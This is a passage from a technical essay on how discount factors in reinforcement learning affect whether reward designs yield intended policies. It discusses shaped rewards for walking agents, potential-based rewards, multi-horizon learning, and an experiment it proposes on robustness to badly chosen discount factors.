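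Kwiatkowski and colleagues add a reward for moving towards the goal, proportional to speed, and show that the best speed is independent of γ exactly when the added reward is 2√(e_s e_w) · v. The total reward per second for walking straight to the goal is then

−e_s − e_w v² + 2√(e_s e_w) · v = −(√e_s − √e_w · v)².

This is zero at the efficient speed and negative at any other, so the efficient speed is best however the designer weights different moments.

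In their experiments, agents rewarded only for saving energy ended up standing still in all five crowd scenarios. Their final energy-use score (lower is better) was about 450 to 460, compared with 67 to 108 for agents also rewarded for moving towards the goal. Other agents first learned to walk with a different reward and then switched to the energy reward alone. At γ = 0.99 they went back to standing still, but at γ = 1 they kept walking efficiently. These results confirm that discounting caused the failure, but the experiments did not vary γ with the added reward in place. The proof also covers only one person walking in a straight line. When people have to wait or walk around each other, they cannot always get a reward of zero, and γ can matter again.

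The same idea works in any task for which the designer knows the optimal values V\*. If each action's reward is R + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), averaged over the possible next states s′, the best actions get a reward of 0 and all others get a negative reward. In the parcel task at γ = 0.95, the first step towards the large parcel gets 0, the first step towards the small one gets −0.18, and idling gets −0.68. The robot then fetches the large parcel at every discount factor, so using a set of discount factors would add nothing. But these rewards have the same weaknesses as rewards that a designer rewrites for another γ.

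### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to test whether several discount factors preserve an intended policy better than one when the designer chooses the values badly. The closest experiment is in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent learned to weight ten discount factors. It still collected a large, time-limited reward when most of the weight was on a value with which an ordinary agent failed. This suggests that a mixture can tolerate some badly chosen weights. However, the ten values covered horizons from 2 to 512 steps as well as γ = 1, and nobody tested the agent without the well-chosen values. The paper also judged the agent by its reward, which may not reflect what a designer intended.

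Learning at many timescales does not necessarily remove the need to choose γ either. Dutenhefner and colleagues tried γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on maze tasks, and 0.99 gave the best average performance. They also used γ to set how many steps the agent treats as one, so raising γ to 0.995 increased that number to an average of 200, which is as long as the recorded episodes in some of the mazes. They suspect this caused part of the drop in performance at 0.995, and they recommend retuning γ for their method.

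*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who adds rewards to influence another agent. Its method protects against mistakes about the agent's reward, imperfect rationality, and unfavourable choices by the agent between equally good actions, but it treats γ as known. In principle, protection against reward errors could also cover a wrong γ, since a designer can rewrite a change in γ as a change in the reward. But the change in the reward can be large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, mistaking a γ of 0.96 for 0.95 is equivalent to a reward error of up to 0.25 per step.

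A direct test could start with small tasks where researchers know the intended policy and can compute every optimal policy exactly. Some tasks should have a window with both a lower and an upper edge, and some should let the agent postpone its choice. For each task, designers would specify the goal with one discount factor, with a set of discount factors and a combination rule, with a separate discount factor for each reward, and with one discount factor and a reward designed to make the window wide. Designers should have the same information about the task and the same number of trial runs for each method.

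The researchers would then perturb the discount factors, first independently and then all in the same direction, and count how often an exact planner still chooses the intended policy. Running the planner first would separate errors in the goal from failures of learning. They could then train agents on the same specifications. Afterwards, they could change the tasks, for example by blocking a corridor, to see which specifications still lead to sensible behaviour.

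The parcel calculations suggest that a majority vote will do better than one guess when errors are independent, but no better than the median of the same guesses. They also suggest that separate discounts will do well only when the agent cannot postpone its choice or keeps track of time. A method would show that several discount factors make a goal more robust only if it beat both the median guess and the redesigned reward when all the values are wrong in the same direction.
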